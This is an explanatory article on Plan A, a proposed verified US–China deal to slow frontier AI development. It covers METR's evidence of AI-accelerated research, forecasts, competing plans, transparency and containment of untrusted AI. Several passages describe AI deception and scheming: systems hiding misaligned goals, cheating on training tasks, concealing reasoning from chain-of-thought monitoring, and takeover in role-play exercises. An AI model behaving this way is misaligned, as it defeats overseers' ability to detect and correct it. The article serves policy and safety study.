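# Plan A and Negotiated Control of Advanced AI: How a Deal to End the Race Would Work

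## The race to automate AI research and the plans proposed in response

Plan A is a proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow the development of artificial intelligence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes it most fully in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. The plan responds to a race among AI companies and their host countries to build systems that can do AI research, and then most other work, without people. Supporters fear that such systems would build better successors faster than anyone could make them safe. Some critics expect slower progress, and others think the plan would give governments too much power.

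### Basic terms

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training creates or changes a model by adjusting these numbers, often for months, until the outputs are good. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Both need compute, the computing power supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres. A company has a limited number of chips at any moment and must divide them between training, experiments and paying customers. Once a model exists, the company can run many copies of it at once, so a model that could do a researcher's job would give its owner a whole research staff.

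Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or society intend. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave one reason why alignment is hard to test. A capable system with the wrong goals might understand its situation and hide those goals until hiding them no longer served it, so developers would discover the failure too late to fix it.

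Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. The AI Futures Project thinks companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years, and does not expect people to keep effective control of them if the race continues. It also worries that, even if alignment went well, a handful of people, or one person, might control the only superintelligent systems in the world for some months.

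### How AI research could feed on itself

AI companies are automating their own jobs before most other people's. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the reverse order would be much better for the world. AI research is a special case because automating it makes further automation easier. A model that writes code, runs experiments and reads the results helps produce a better model, which then does the same work faster or does parts its predecessor could not.

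Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three links. A more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort (which also includes the compute used in experiments), and more effort yields a more capable model. Davidson's key question is whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate even if the stock of chips stays the same.

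In a simple model, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and "software quality" is the amount of useful AI work that one chip can deliver. Doubling software quality then doubles the research workforce. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles each time a company doubles its total research effort to date. Progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1, because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, and slows down if *r* is less than 1.

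Suppose software quality *S* is proportional to *R*^*r*, where *R* is the research effort so far, and *R* grows at a rate proportional to *S*. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the next two take about eight and a half months and six months with *r* = 2, or two years and four years with *r* = 0.5. An intelligence explosion, meaning rapid and accelerating progress caused by AI systems improving their successors, occurs when *r* stays above 1 for long enough to matter. It cannot stay there forever. In the *r* = 2 example, progress would become infinite in under four years, so some physical limit has to stop it first.

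### The evidence of late 2026

Until recently this was mostly theory. The best evidence so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic is one of the leading AI companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks investigating inside the company, with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. It interviewed about fifteen of Anthropic's staff and studied the company's internal figures on benchmarks, chips, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment for the work.

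METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of progress in one. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and that it was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

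METR guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, the figure that matters most for the feedback loop, but called the judgment substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It also notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster, so the 80% is the figure outsiders are least able to check.

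*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains step by step why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

- Capabilities grow through better algorithms and through more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the speed-up.
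- Better algorithms come from labour and from experiments, which need compute. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. That brings today's figure to perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold productivity boost from the company's internal models. This matches Cotra's estimate, but the match is only suggestive because people are poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has. The threshold is AI-driven progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate.

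Anthropic has also published a chart of its research and development tasks by level of automation, but the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that the top level, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, is still at 0%.

### Forecasts

Forecast dates for automating AI research have moved much earlier within the year. In February 2026, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gave a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research and development, using eight parameters and deliberately conservative assumptions. In July, Kokotajlo's median for full automation was the end of 2028.

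In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI for which the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. Going from an excess of 1 to an excess of 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder's arrival in spring 2028. The initial twofold speed-up is uncertain, however. The update cites a METR study that found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought too low, and an April survey of Anthropic's employees in which the average answer was 4 times.

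METR's November report made these numbers outdated within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was under 4% in the most aggressive version of their model. All of them, including Kokotajlo, now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows things down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Many discussions of Plan A still quote Kokotajlo's end-of-2028 median, which is out of date.

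The new forecast deserves some caution because most of its inputs describe one company. Lifland and colleagues tried several simple extrapolations, most of which point to some time between July 2027 and mid-2028. These rely largely on METR's estimate for Anthropic, Anthropic's automation chart, and its employees' reports of their own productivity. If those figures are too high, the methods will be wrong in the same direction. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and said the modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

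### The dispute over fast progress

Limited compute is the most concrete reason for doubt. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a thousand brilliant AI researchers waiting for the same data centre will make little progress. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, doubling the labour while the number of chips stays fixed multiplies total effort by only about 1.4. *r* then has to exceed 2 instead of 1 before progress accelerates.

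Davidson thinks the METR findings rule out the strongest form of this objection, which he has seen economists endorse. Extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace, and chips have not prevented this. Chips could still become the limit later, which he has always considered the more plausible version of the objection. Many new algorithms may also show their value only in ever larger training runs, in which case a fixed stock of chips would hold back progress however clever the researchers were. The findings led Davidson to consider early automation of AI research much more likely but an explosion afterwards only moderately more likely, though much of the public argument treats these as a single claim.

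Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, disputes the third link in the loop, from effort to capability. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* includes remarks in which Naam says that "steep power law diminishing returns" make a takeoff driven by software alone unlikely. Under such a power law, each further gain takes a multiple of the input needed for the last. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling the result takes about a thousand times the input. Naam took up the sceptic's side again in September in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026).

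Diminishing returns alone do not settle the matter, because the believers' equation already includes them. The number *r* measures how steep they are, and AI labour, unlike most inputs, can also grow by multiples. The disagreement is therefore about the value of *r*, which nobody has measured well. METR's work counts somewhat against Naam. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But one year of fast progress at one company is a short period from which to judge how returns diminish. Some of the recent gains also came from reinforcement learning, a way of training models by trial and error that may not keep producing gains at the same rate.

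Narayanan doubts the link between automating tasks and making progress. Many software teams now use AI to write nearly all their code. They ship somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and the benefit to users remains unclear. He expects the same in research, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people keeping the hard-to-define work in between. He also warns that individual scientists can become more productive while science as a whole slows, partly because everyone using similar models ends up with similar ideas. METR's study partly addresses his doubts because it measured how good the models were rather than how busy the researchers were. But it relied on benchmarks, and Narayanan argues that real progress becomes visible only in retrospect.

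The journalist Timothy B. Lee objects to a later step in the argument. Mowshowitz quotes him as finding *AI 2040* so implausible that he hardly knew where to begin. Lee describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies something close to omnipotence and people, like him, who do not. His view is compatible with everything METR found, because a system that is superb at AI research would still have to deal with laws, procurement rules, physical experiments and people who do not trust it. These obstacles matter a great deal for forecasts of economic growth, but less for the feedback loop in AI research, since an AI company needs nobody's permission to use its models in its own laboratory.

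In posts that Mowshowitz reproduces, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said that the two camps assume different speeds of progress and then accuse each other of being naive about everything else. If AI is a normal technology, controls on chips look like a power grab and the detractors are right. If superintelligence is possible by 2030, trusting that the transition will go well by default is naive. Buterin does not know which is true. He suggested that both sides agree in advance on alarming events, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make a slowdown a serious option, which both could accept because each expects to be proved right.

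Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and who would honour it, given how many supposed red lines the industry has already crossed. He accepts Buterin's diagnosis, and says that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off should oppose Plan A outright. Buterin's triggers also have a timing problem, because mass unemployment would probably come well after AI research was automated, when the loop had already been running for some time. Measuring the pace of research would give an earlier signal. Anthropic's policy already contains a threshold based on that pace, although the company itself decides when it has been crossed.

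### Two ladders of plans

People who accept that fast progress is possible still disagree about what to do. Two sets of plans are easy to confuse because they use nearly the same letters and because Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the first and co-wrote the second.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks plans by political will and the time it allows for safety work. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months to work on alignment, then hands the work over to AI systems in a way that might be rather "janky". In Plan D, the company has almost no lead, and a small team inside it does what it can with limited compute. Plan E involves almost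 no effort.

The AI Futures Project sorts its plans by what the United States might do. Mowshowitz summarises Plan A as a deal with China, Plan B as sabotaging other countries' projects to gain time, Plan C as "burn the lead", Plan D as a race to superintelligence, and Plan S as shutting everything down.

| Plan | Greenblatt, October 2025 | AI Futures Project, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | International agreement; about ten years | US–China deal to slow down |
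| B | US government secures one to three years | Sabotage rivals to gain time |
| C | Leading company uses a lead of two to nine months | Spend the lead on safety |
| D | Small safety team, almost no lead | Race to superintelligence |
| E | Almost no safety effort | No equivalent |
| S | No equivalent | Halt advanced AI development |

The two versions of Plan A match closely, since the scenario delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The versions of Plan B differ more, because Greenblatt's specifies only a lead of one to three years, while the later one specifies sabotage as the way to get a lead. Sabotage would also have to slow China down more than theft speeds it up. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model too, which would erase the lead.

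Plan C depends less on governments and more on the leading company's willingness to hold back while its rivals catch up. Its lead may be short. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts the best Chinese models about four months behind on the ECI, though it says the index probably understates the true gap, and other American companies may be closer. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably not be enough to solve alignment, and the AI Futures Project does not expect the leader to slow down voluntarily.

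Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project use "Plan D" for different situations. In Greenblatt's version, people are still working on safety. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. The AI Futures Project's version is simply the race. Mowshowitz thinks the world was on that path before Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that drew the US government into decisions about AI releases, and that it mostly still is.

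Greenblatt attaches rough odds of an AI takeover to his plans, from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. The essay on political will cites the fall from 45% under Plan D to 7% under Plan A as a reason to campaign for an agreement. In 2025 Greenblatt concluded nearly the opposite, that most effort should go into Plans C and D. A table that Charbel Raphael posted on the Alignment Forum gives Plan A a 5% chance of happening and Plan D 45%. When each plan's chance is multiplied by its takeover risk, Plan D accounts for more than half of the total danger. Working on Plan D therefore makes sense for people who take the political situation as given, but those who think they can change it should push for Plan A, as the AI Futures Project does. All these figures are guesses, and Greenblatt made his a year before METR's findings.

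Those findings also suggest that a deal in 2029, when the United States and China reach theirs in *AI 2040*, may be too late. If the authors' newer forecast is right, companies will have superhuman AI researchers about two years before that. Lifland and colleagues now call for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowing of frontier development, with an international agreement to follow.

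## What Plan A asks the United States and China to do

*AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo (*AI 2040 Plan A thread*), sets out the agreement as a year-by-year story, with more than a dozen supplements on the details. The AI Futures Project presents it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices in the story, while every other country behaves realistically, even if that means trying to thwart America. The terms therefore have to work for two governments that each expect the other to cheat.

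### The four principles

Kokotajlo set out the principles of the deal in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The most important is to buy time. The two governments would ban rapid intelligence explosions so that AI research kept advancing every year, but at roughly the pace of the past two decades. The next is total research transparency, which would require AI developers to publish their training methods and research findings. Customers' conversations with chatbots would stay private.

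The plan would also spread AI widely, so that several companies in several countries had systems of similar ability. Kokotajlo expects this to follow largely from the ban, which would keep a small lead from becoming an overwhelming one, and from the transparency, which would let other companies read the leader's methods and catch up. A company six months behind its rival has a somewhat worse product at an ordinary pace of research, but during an intelligence explosion the same delay could become an enormous gap in ability.

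Finally, progress has to be reversible. Countries would keep building chips during a slowdown, and this compute overhang would make any renewed race faster than the original one. The plan therefore has them destroy the newer chips if the deal collapses.

Each country would regulate its own companies, and there would be no world regulator, but every country could see what the others were doing and allowing. If China's regulator approved a training run that alarmed Washington, American officials would see it in the published logs. They would then have to complain, bargain or threaten until China changed its mind or they accepted the risk. Kokotajlo expects a lot of yelling at first, and hopes technical experts would later run a more formal process. He compares the arrangement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose staffs were in constant contact even while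 the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project. The agreement would begin with the US and China, then take in every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. These countries would form the Consortium, which would agree on the joint limits.

### From the 2029 deal to the 2040 handover

In the scenario, AI is the main issue of the 2028 US presidential election, and the new president makes the deal with China in 2029. Companies then stop training new models for about six months. During this pause, the two countries convert existing data centres into ones that can only run finished models, and start building new data centres where training will take place in the open.

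Training resumes under a capability ceiling, an agreed limit on how capable AI systems may be. The United States and China raise the ceiling at the same time and at the same rate. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models, which people everywhere can use. Alexander describes the aim as going as fast as possible without compromising on safety, which is quite different from what most people mean by a slowdown.

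By the middle of the decade, AI systems are as good as the best human experts at basically every profession, and they are cheaper and faster. The governments then cap AI capabilities at that level, but companies can keep adding copies, so AI continues to transform the economy throughout the pause.

In the story, governments give AI systems what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government in 2040, once researchers are confident that the systems are aligned. People still decide policy, but AI systems have the final say over the most dangerous powers. If someone attempting a coup tried to launch nuclear missiles, the AI system controlling them would refuse. Superintelligence follows soon after.

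| Date in the scenario | Event |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China make the deal; training stops for about six months |
| 2030 | The inspection system is ready and development resumes |
| Early 2030s | The two countries raise the capability ceiling together |
| 2035 | Systems match top human experts; the long pause begins |
| 2038–39 | Alignment becomes a science and people begin to trust AI systems |
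| 2040 | Handover to trusted AI, then superintelligence |

Summaries disagree about some of these dates. The AI Futures Project's announcement says that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal, but the scenario's branch about an unrestrained race puts it in 2031. In his interview, Kokotajlo placed the long pause in the mid-2030s at one point and the late 2030s at another, while the scenario's timeline has it running from 2035 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten says the AI systems do about ten years of alignment work during this five-year pause. The decade that people associate with Plan A is the whole delay to superintelligence, and only about half of it is a true pause.

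Alexander gives several reasons for not going slower. Agreements between rivals break down. The nuclear treaty with Iran barely lasted two years, and even the START treaties, which lasted for decades, have now expired. A secret project would have longer to succeed, and chips and algorithms would keep improving until a dangerous system no longer needed a giant data centre. Other dangers that AI might help reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would also persist. Kokotajlo recalls that the team's modelling put the optimum close to ten years, but he thinks the people in charge should pause for longer if alignment research went badly, and perhaps move faster if the systems looked well aligned and the next US administration had promised to abandon the deal.

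### Why capability comes from chips

In *AI 2040*, AI systems have to become much more capable between 2030 and 2035. The Consortium steers companies to get most of the improvement from training compute, and it restricts work on new algorithms, which here include model designs, training recipes and data.

Inspectors can count chips and governments can switch them off, but nobody can recall an algorithm once it is public. Suppose a model's capability depends on the compute used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Licensed companies could then use 100 times as much compute without helping a secret project that has a fixed stock of chips, but if researchers published algorithms that were 100 times as efficient, the secret project could use them too. Alexander argues that enough algorithmic progress would eventually make dangerous training possible on the hardware of a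 university department. No agreement between countries that distrust each other could survive that, because anyone could hide so little hardware.

The authors expect transparency to reduce the incentive for forbidden research, since a company that has to publish a discovery cannot keep the profits from it for long. Some readers replied that being first would still be worth something. A harder problem is deciding which research breaks the rules. In one reader's example, an Indian company publishes a dull paper about making its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the new model is also slightly smarter, but the benchmarks do not show it and the paper is too vague to reproduce. Meanwhile, the American regulator is busy with complaints about European bias and Brazilian persuasion. Inspectors can count chips, but deciding whether a change in training counts as forbidden progress takes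 judgment, and such cases would come up constantly.

### How the pause is meant to solve alignment

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if people did all the research, even a decade would probably be too short to solve alignment. The plan is for AI systems to do most of this research, although people cannot fully trust them at the start. Until people can, safety depends on containing the systems in guarded data centres, where people and other AI systems monitor them.

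The extra time would first let researchers fix how they train models. Some coding tasks used in training today are impossible to solve honestly, so a model can earn its reward only by cheating. Companies try to remove these tasks, but in a race this is not their highest priority. They may also have to choose between reasoning that people can read and reasoning that may be more efficient. Current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, known as a chain of thought. A model that instead passed dense internal representations to itself, often called "neuralese", might be several times more efficient, but its reasoning would be much harder to follow. A company that is not racing can accept the slower, readable kind.

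After a few years of such work, Kokotajlo expects to have systems that are honest and cooperative as far as anyone can tell, with a good scientific account of how training made them so. They would still be neural networks, and nobody could guarantee their behaviour in untested situations. Companies would then run vast numbers of them to work on how to provide such guarantees. A billion systems thinking at 100 times human speed would do 100 billion researcher-years of work each year. They might find designs that let people prove things about how a system will behave, and each trusted generation could help design the next. If no solution appeared, governments could extend the pause indefinitely.

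Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, doubt that the process would get that far. Kokotajlo says they expect officials to approve systems that only seem aligned, in which case the billion researchers would be pursuing something other than the intended goal. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, discussing AI progress in general, has observed that thousands of clever, hard-working psychologists have not made robust progress on understanding the mind. A billion AI researchers might have the same trouble, particularly where nobody can easily check the results.

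The handover requires AI systems with good judgment as well as honesty, because they would have to reason about what people ought to value. In a reply to readers of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one author conceded that making AI systems philosophically competent may be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. Plan A mostly relies on many people having years of access to roughly human-level systems and, with luck, making progress on the problem.

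### Total research transparency

Other countries can only object to dangerous research if they can see it. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra calls transparency the "beating heart" of the plan. Cotra writes that, to a first approximation, everyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run any experiment the researcher can run.

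There are a few exceptions. Data centres would keep their customers' data private. A model's weights, the numbers that make it up, would stay locked away even from the company's own researchers. This would help prevent misuse, because a terrorist who had the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Cotra's argument comes from experience with a public report that METR had recently spent months on, about the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to show in advance that each question was obviously connected to that risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies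 could redact whatever they liked. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss the full evidence. When wider discussion began, outsiders quickly raised considerations the group had missed.

Under total research transparency, scientists would not have to know in advance which facts will matter. Even vague rules would also be easier to enforce. For example, several companies have said they will not put too much training pressure on their models' chains of thought, because a model trained to produce pleasing thoughts may learn to hide the others. Nobody can define "too much" precisely, but if the training were public, researchers at rival companies, who have the expertise and an incentive to complain, could point out a violation as it happened.

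Openness would also make it harder for a company or a president to give AI systems secret loyalties. Kokotajlo compares published training methods to the ingredients on a food label, which do not prove a product is healthy but are much better than the manufacturer's word. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn opposes the plan and argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the agreement lacks real decision procedures. But 1a3orn likes the openness, and thinks people cannot understand what is happening in AI without open, reproducible science.

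Kokotajlo and his co-authors disagreed about how much openness the plan needs. He pushed for total transparency, while some of them thought that ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He would be very happy to get independent auditors with access to the underlying records, but he worries that companies or governments could corrupt them, and that auditors who cannot discuss what they see will miss things. The team has some evidence from about ten role-playing exercises that began with the US and China already interested in a deal like Plan A. In one, the players restricted compute without looking at what people used it for. They made little progress on alignment, a new US administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo thinks something similar happened roughly twice. This is weak evidence, since the exercises were few and their outcomes depended on the players'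 judgment, but it illustrates how countries could slow AI development and still waste the extra time.

Cotra acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects the world to end up with a more limited system based on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop. Kokotajlo also suspects that total transparency is the part of the plan least likely to happen.

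### The dispute over publishing

The most serious objection is that openness would spread dangerous knowledge. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers who are free to publish will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on giant data centres useless. Steven Byrnes, an independent alignment researcher, expects that once such a method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could build a superintelligence from scratch.

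The commenter would do nearly the opposite of Plan A. Advanced AI research would require a security clearance, sharing it would be a serious crime, and American and Chinese officials would work permanently in each other's laboratories. The United States has long restricted the publication of military radar and nuclear research. The policy would be meant to slow science, because most progress has come from people giving ideas away. Google, for instance, freely published the paper that introduced the transformer, the model design OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on.

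One author replied that restricting speech does the usual harm and would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe. The author was open to a stricter version if there were enough political will and someone could reduce the harm. Another participant objected that if the American and Chinese governments watched each other's research and kept it from everyone else, as the commenter proposed, both would learn of the dangerous algorithm and each could secretly run it. Secrecy would keep the algorithm from smaller groups but would not stop either government from breaking the agreement. The commenter accepted that this would still be very bad, and valued the restrictions mainly for the delay.

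Much depends on whether powerful algorithms work well without a lot of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the transformer with an older design called the LSTM. Switching to the transformer was worth about six times as much compute in training runs of about 10^15 operations, and 28 times as much at about 10^17. If most algorithms behave like this, a small group that copied a published method would gain much less from it than a large company would. That supports the authors, but both runs are tiny by current standards, and a sixfold gain is still substantial. The commenter also fears a new kind of algorithm, which results about the transformer cannot rule out.

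Publication also conflicts with the principle of reversibility. If the deal fails, governments can destroy the new chips, but they cannot make people forget ten years of published research. Some readers therefore wanted a policy that governments could change later. Plan A accepts that ideas will spread, and relies on the restrictions on algorithmic research to keep the most dangerous ones from appearing. Transparency is safest if those restrictions work, but they are among the hardest parts of the plan to enforce. Kokotajlo adds that publishing may make little difference with China, which might steal the research anyway, but that argument does not apply to the tens of thousands of smaller groups that worry Byrnes.

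### Forecast or wish

The AI Futures Project paid Ngo to criticise drafts of the scenario and asked him to publish his remaining objections when it came out. He accuses the authors of selective optimism. In his view, *AI 2040* is an optimistic forecast that leaves out what the authors consider implausible as well as what they consider undesirable. When something appears in the story, readers cannot tell whether the authors want it or included it for realism.

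Ngo's main example is the handover to AI, which could be meant as the best future imaginable, the most realistic of the good ones, or the easiest to sell. He would want it to happen far more slowly, because ordinary people could not understand and consent to such a change in the two years after alignment becomes a science. He also doubts that anyone wants the scenario's pace of change, which it describes as "five centuries in five years". If even safety advocates present this as the most caution that politics will allow, they may make anything slower look unrealistic. He advised removing every date after the deal, and worries that many people will learn only that the plan hands the world to AI by 2040.

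The early coverage partly supports Ngo. Mowshowitz expects most people who react to the plan to reduce it to a few sentences without ever reading it. But Axios' *First look* (2026), which had the story first, described a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, so its readers saw the date as a postponement. Krier, another critic, shares Ngo's complaint about mixing fact and wish. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes him as saying that such scenarios blend description, prediction and advice into one story, whose detail gives a false sense of coherence.

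The supplement "Plan A assumptions" lists the plan's main recommendations. Everything else in Plan A is meant as a prediction of what would happen if governments followed them. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he feels "a bit bad" about the confusion between the two and that his team could have been clearer. His example was the citizens' dividend, a payment to the public out of the wealth that AI creates. The team recommends the dividend, but it only predicts that foreigners would receive smaller payments, and it would prefer equal payments in the long run.

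This helps with the dividend but less with the dates. Kokotajlo says that nobody in 2037 should stick to a plan written in 2026, and Alexander says that superintelligence follows the handover so quickly only for the narrative. He would let the AI systems take until 2100 after the handover if they needed to. The year in the title is therefore not really a recommendation, which is a good reason to leave the dates out, as Ngo advises.

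Ngo also thinks Plan A takes rivalry with China too much for granted. He expects AI to cause enough political trouble inside both countries to make their leaders cautious, and he thinks a treaty would be sturdier if it grew out of domestic regulation. Kokotajlo has since moved towards this second view, and now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to match it.

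### The risk that remains

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and compares this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". His figure is a guess, as is Greenblatt's 7%, which covered only an AI takeover. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a system they wrongly believe to be safe. This would probably happen in the early years, when regulators have the least experience and outside scientists have had little time to study the published research. His next concern is that the deal breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI.

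He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse, though he and his co-authors give it, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. Overall, he expects that people will not solve these problems in time.

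## Jobs, growth and income under a slowdown

Plan A restricts how capable AI systems may become, but not which jobs they may do. A company that cannot train a more capable model can still run more copies of the one it has, sell it to more customers and build better software around it. In July 2026, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if all AI progress stopped then, the next twenty years would bring a change comparable to the internet, because businesses had barely begun to explore what existing models could do. Plan A would allow much more change than that, because its capability ceiling rises until AI systems match the best people in every profession.

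The slowdown would also change the order in which jobs are automated. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to automate their own jobs last instead of first, and limits on automated AI research would push them toward doing so. Disruption would then reach office workers before AI researchers, although office workers would probably still keep their jobs longer than in an unrestrained race.

### From artificial workers to explosive growth

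Plan A's growth forecast starts from the size of the workforce. The human population grows by at most a couple of percent a year, but the number of AI workers can grow as fast as factories make chips and robots. Kokotajlo expects that number to double once or twice a year. At first, AI workers can do only desk jobs and account for a small part of the economy, so their growth barely affects overall growth. Robots then let them do physical work as well. Once they outnumber human workers, the whole economy grows roughly as fast as their number does.

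In the scenario, output is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, doubling every thirteen and a half months. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work, compared with about half today. The AI Futures Project has world output growing about 200-fold over the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. Kokotajlo imagines people living in new apartment buildings built by robots, richer than ever, and finding the experience "bewildering and scary".

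Some economic theory supports the general direction. Yale economist Restrepo (2025) works out what happens in the long run if computers can do all economically valuable work. Growth comes to depend on the supply of compute, wages settle at the cost of the compute that could do the same job, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. But this is a long-run result, and Plan A depends on most of it happening within about ten years.

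### The growth cap and the citizens' dividend

The governments in the story decide that even this is too fast, partly because they fear each other. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. The American economy's size relative to China's would then increase by a factor of 1.25 each year (2.5/2). If the two started out equal, America's economy would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years (1.25^10 ≈ 9.3), and America could easily overpower China. Both countries are better off agreeing to a common limit, provided each can check that the other is keeping to it.

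They therefore confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, which all parties monitor, and cap the production of robots and compute. Companies need permits, which they can trade. Kokotajlo says this holds growth to about one doubling a year, so the 85% already reflects these limits. In 2032, the American cap is 80 million robots and compute equivalent to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. The caps would be difficult to negotiate. China has more robots and the United States has more compute, so each would want a different starting point, and the parties would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

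The US government pays out most of the permit fees as a citizens' dividend, an equal payment to every American adult. Accounts of its size conflict. Alexander says it rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes the scenario as starting at $45,000 in 2032 and reaching $1 million in 2035 and $10 million in 2040. Nevin Freeman's podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, with two of the authors, gives the same figures for 2035 and 2040. Alexander's figures are adjusted for extreme deflation, because AI makes most goods much cheaper, and the scenario ties the dividend to the supply of compute. The sums are best read as a rough guide to what people could buy.

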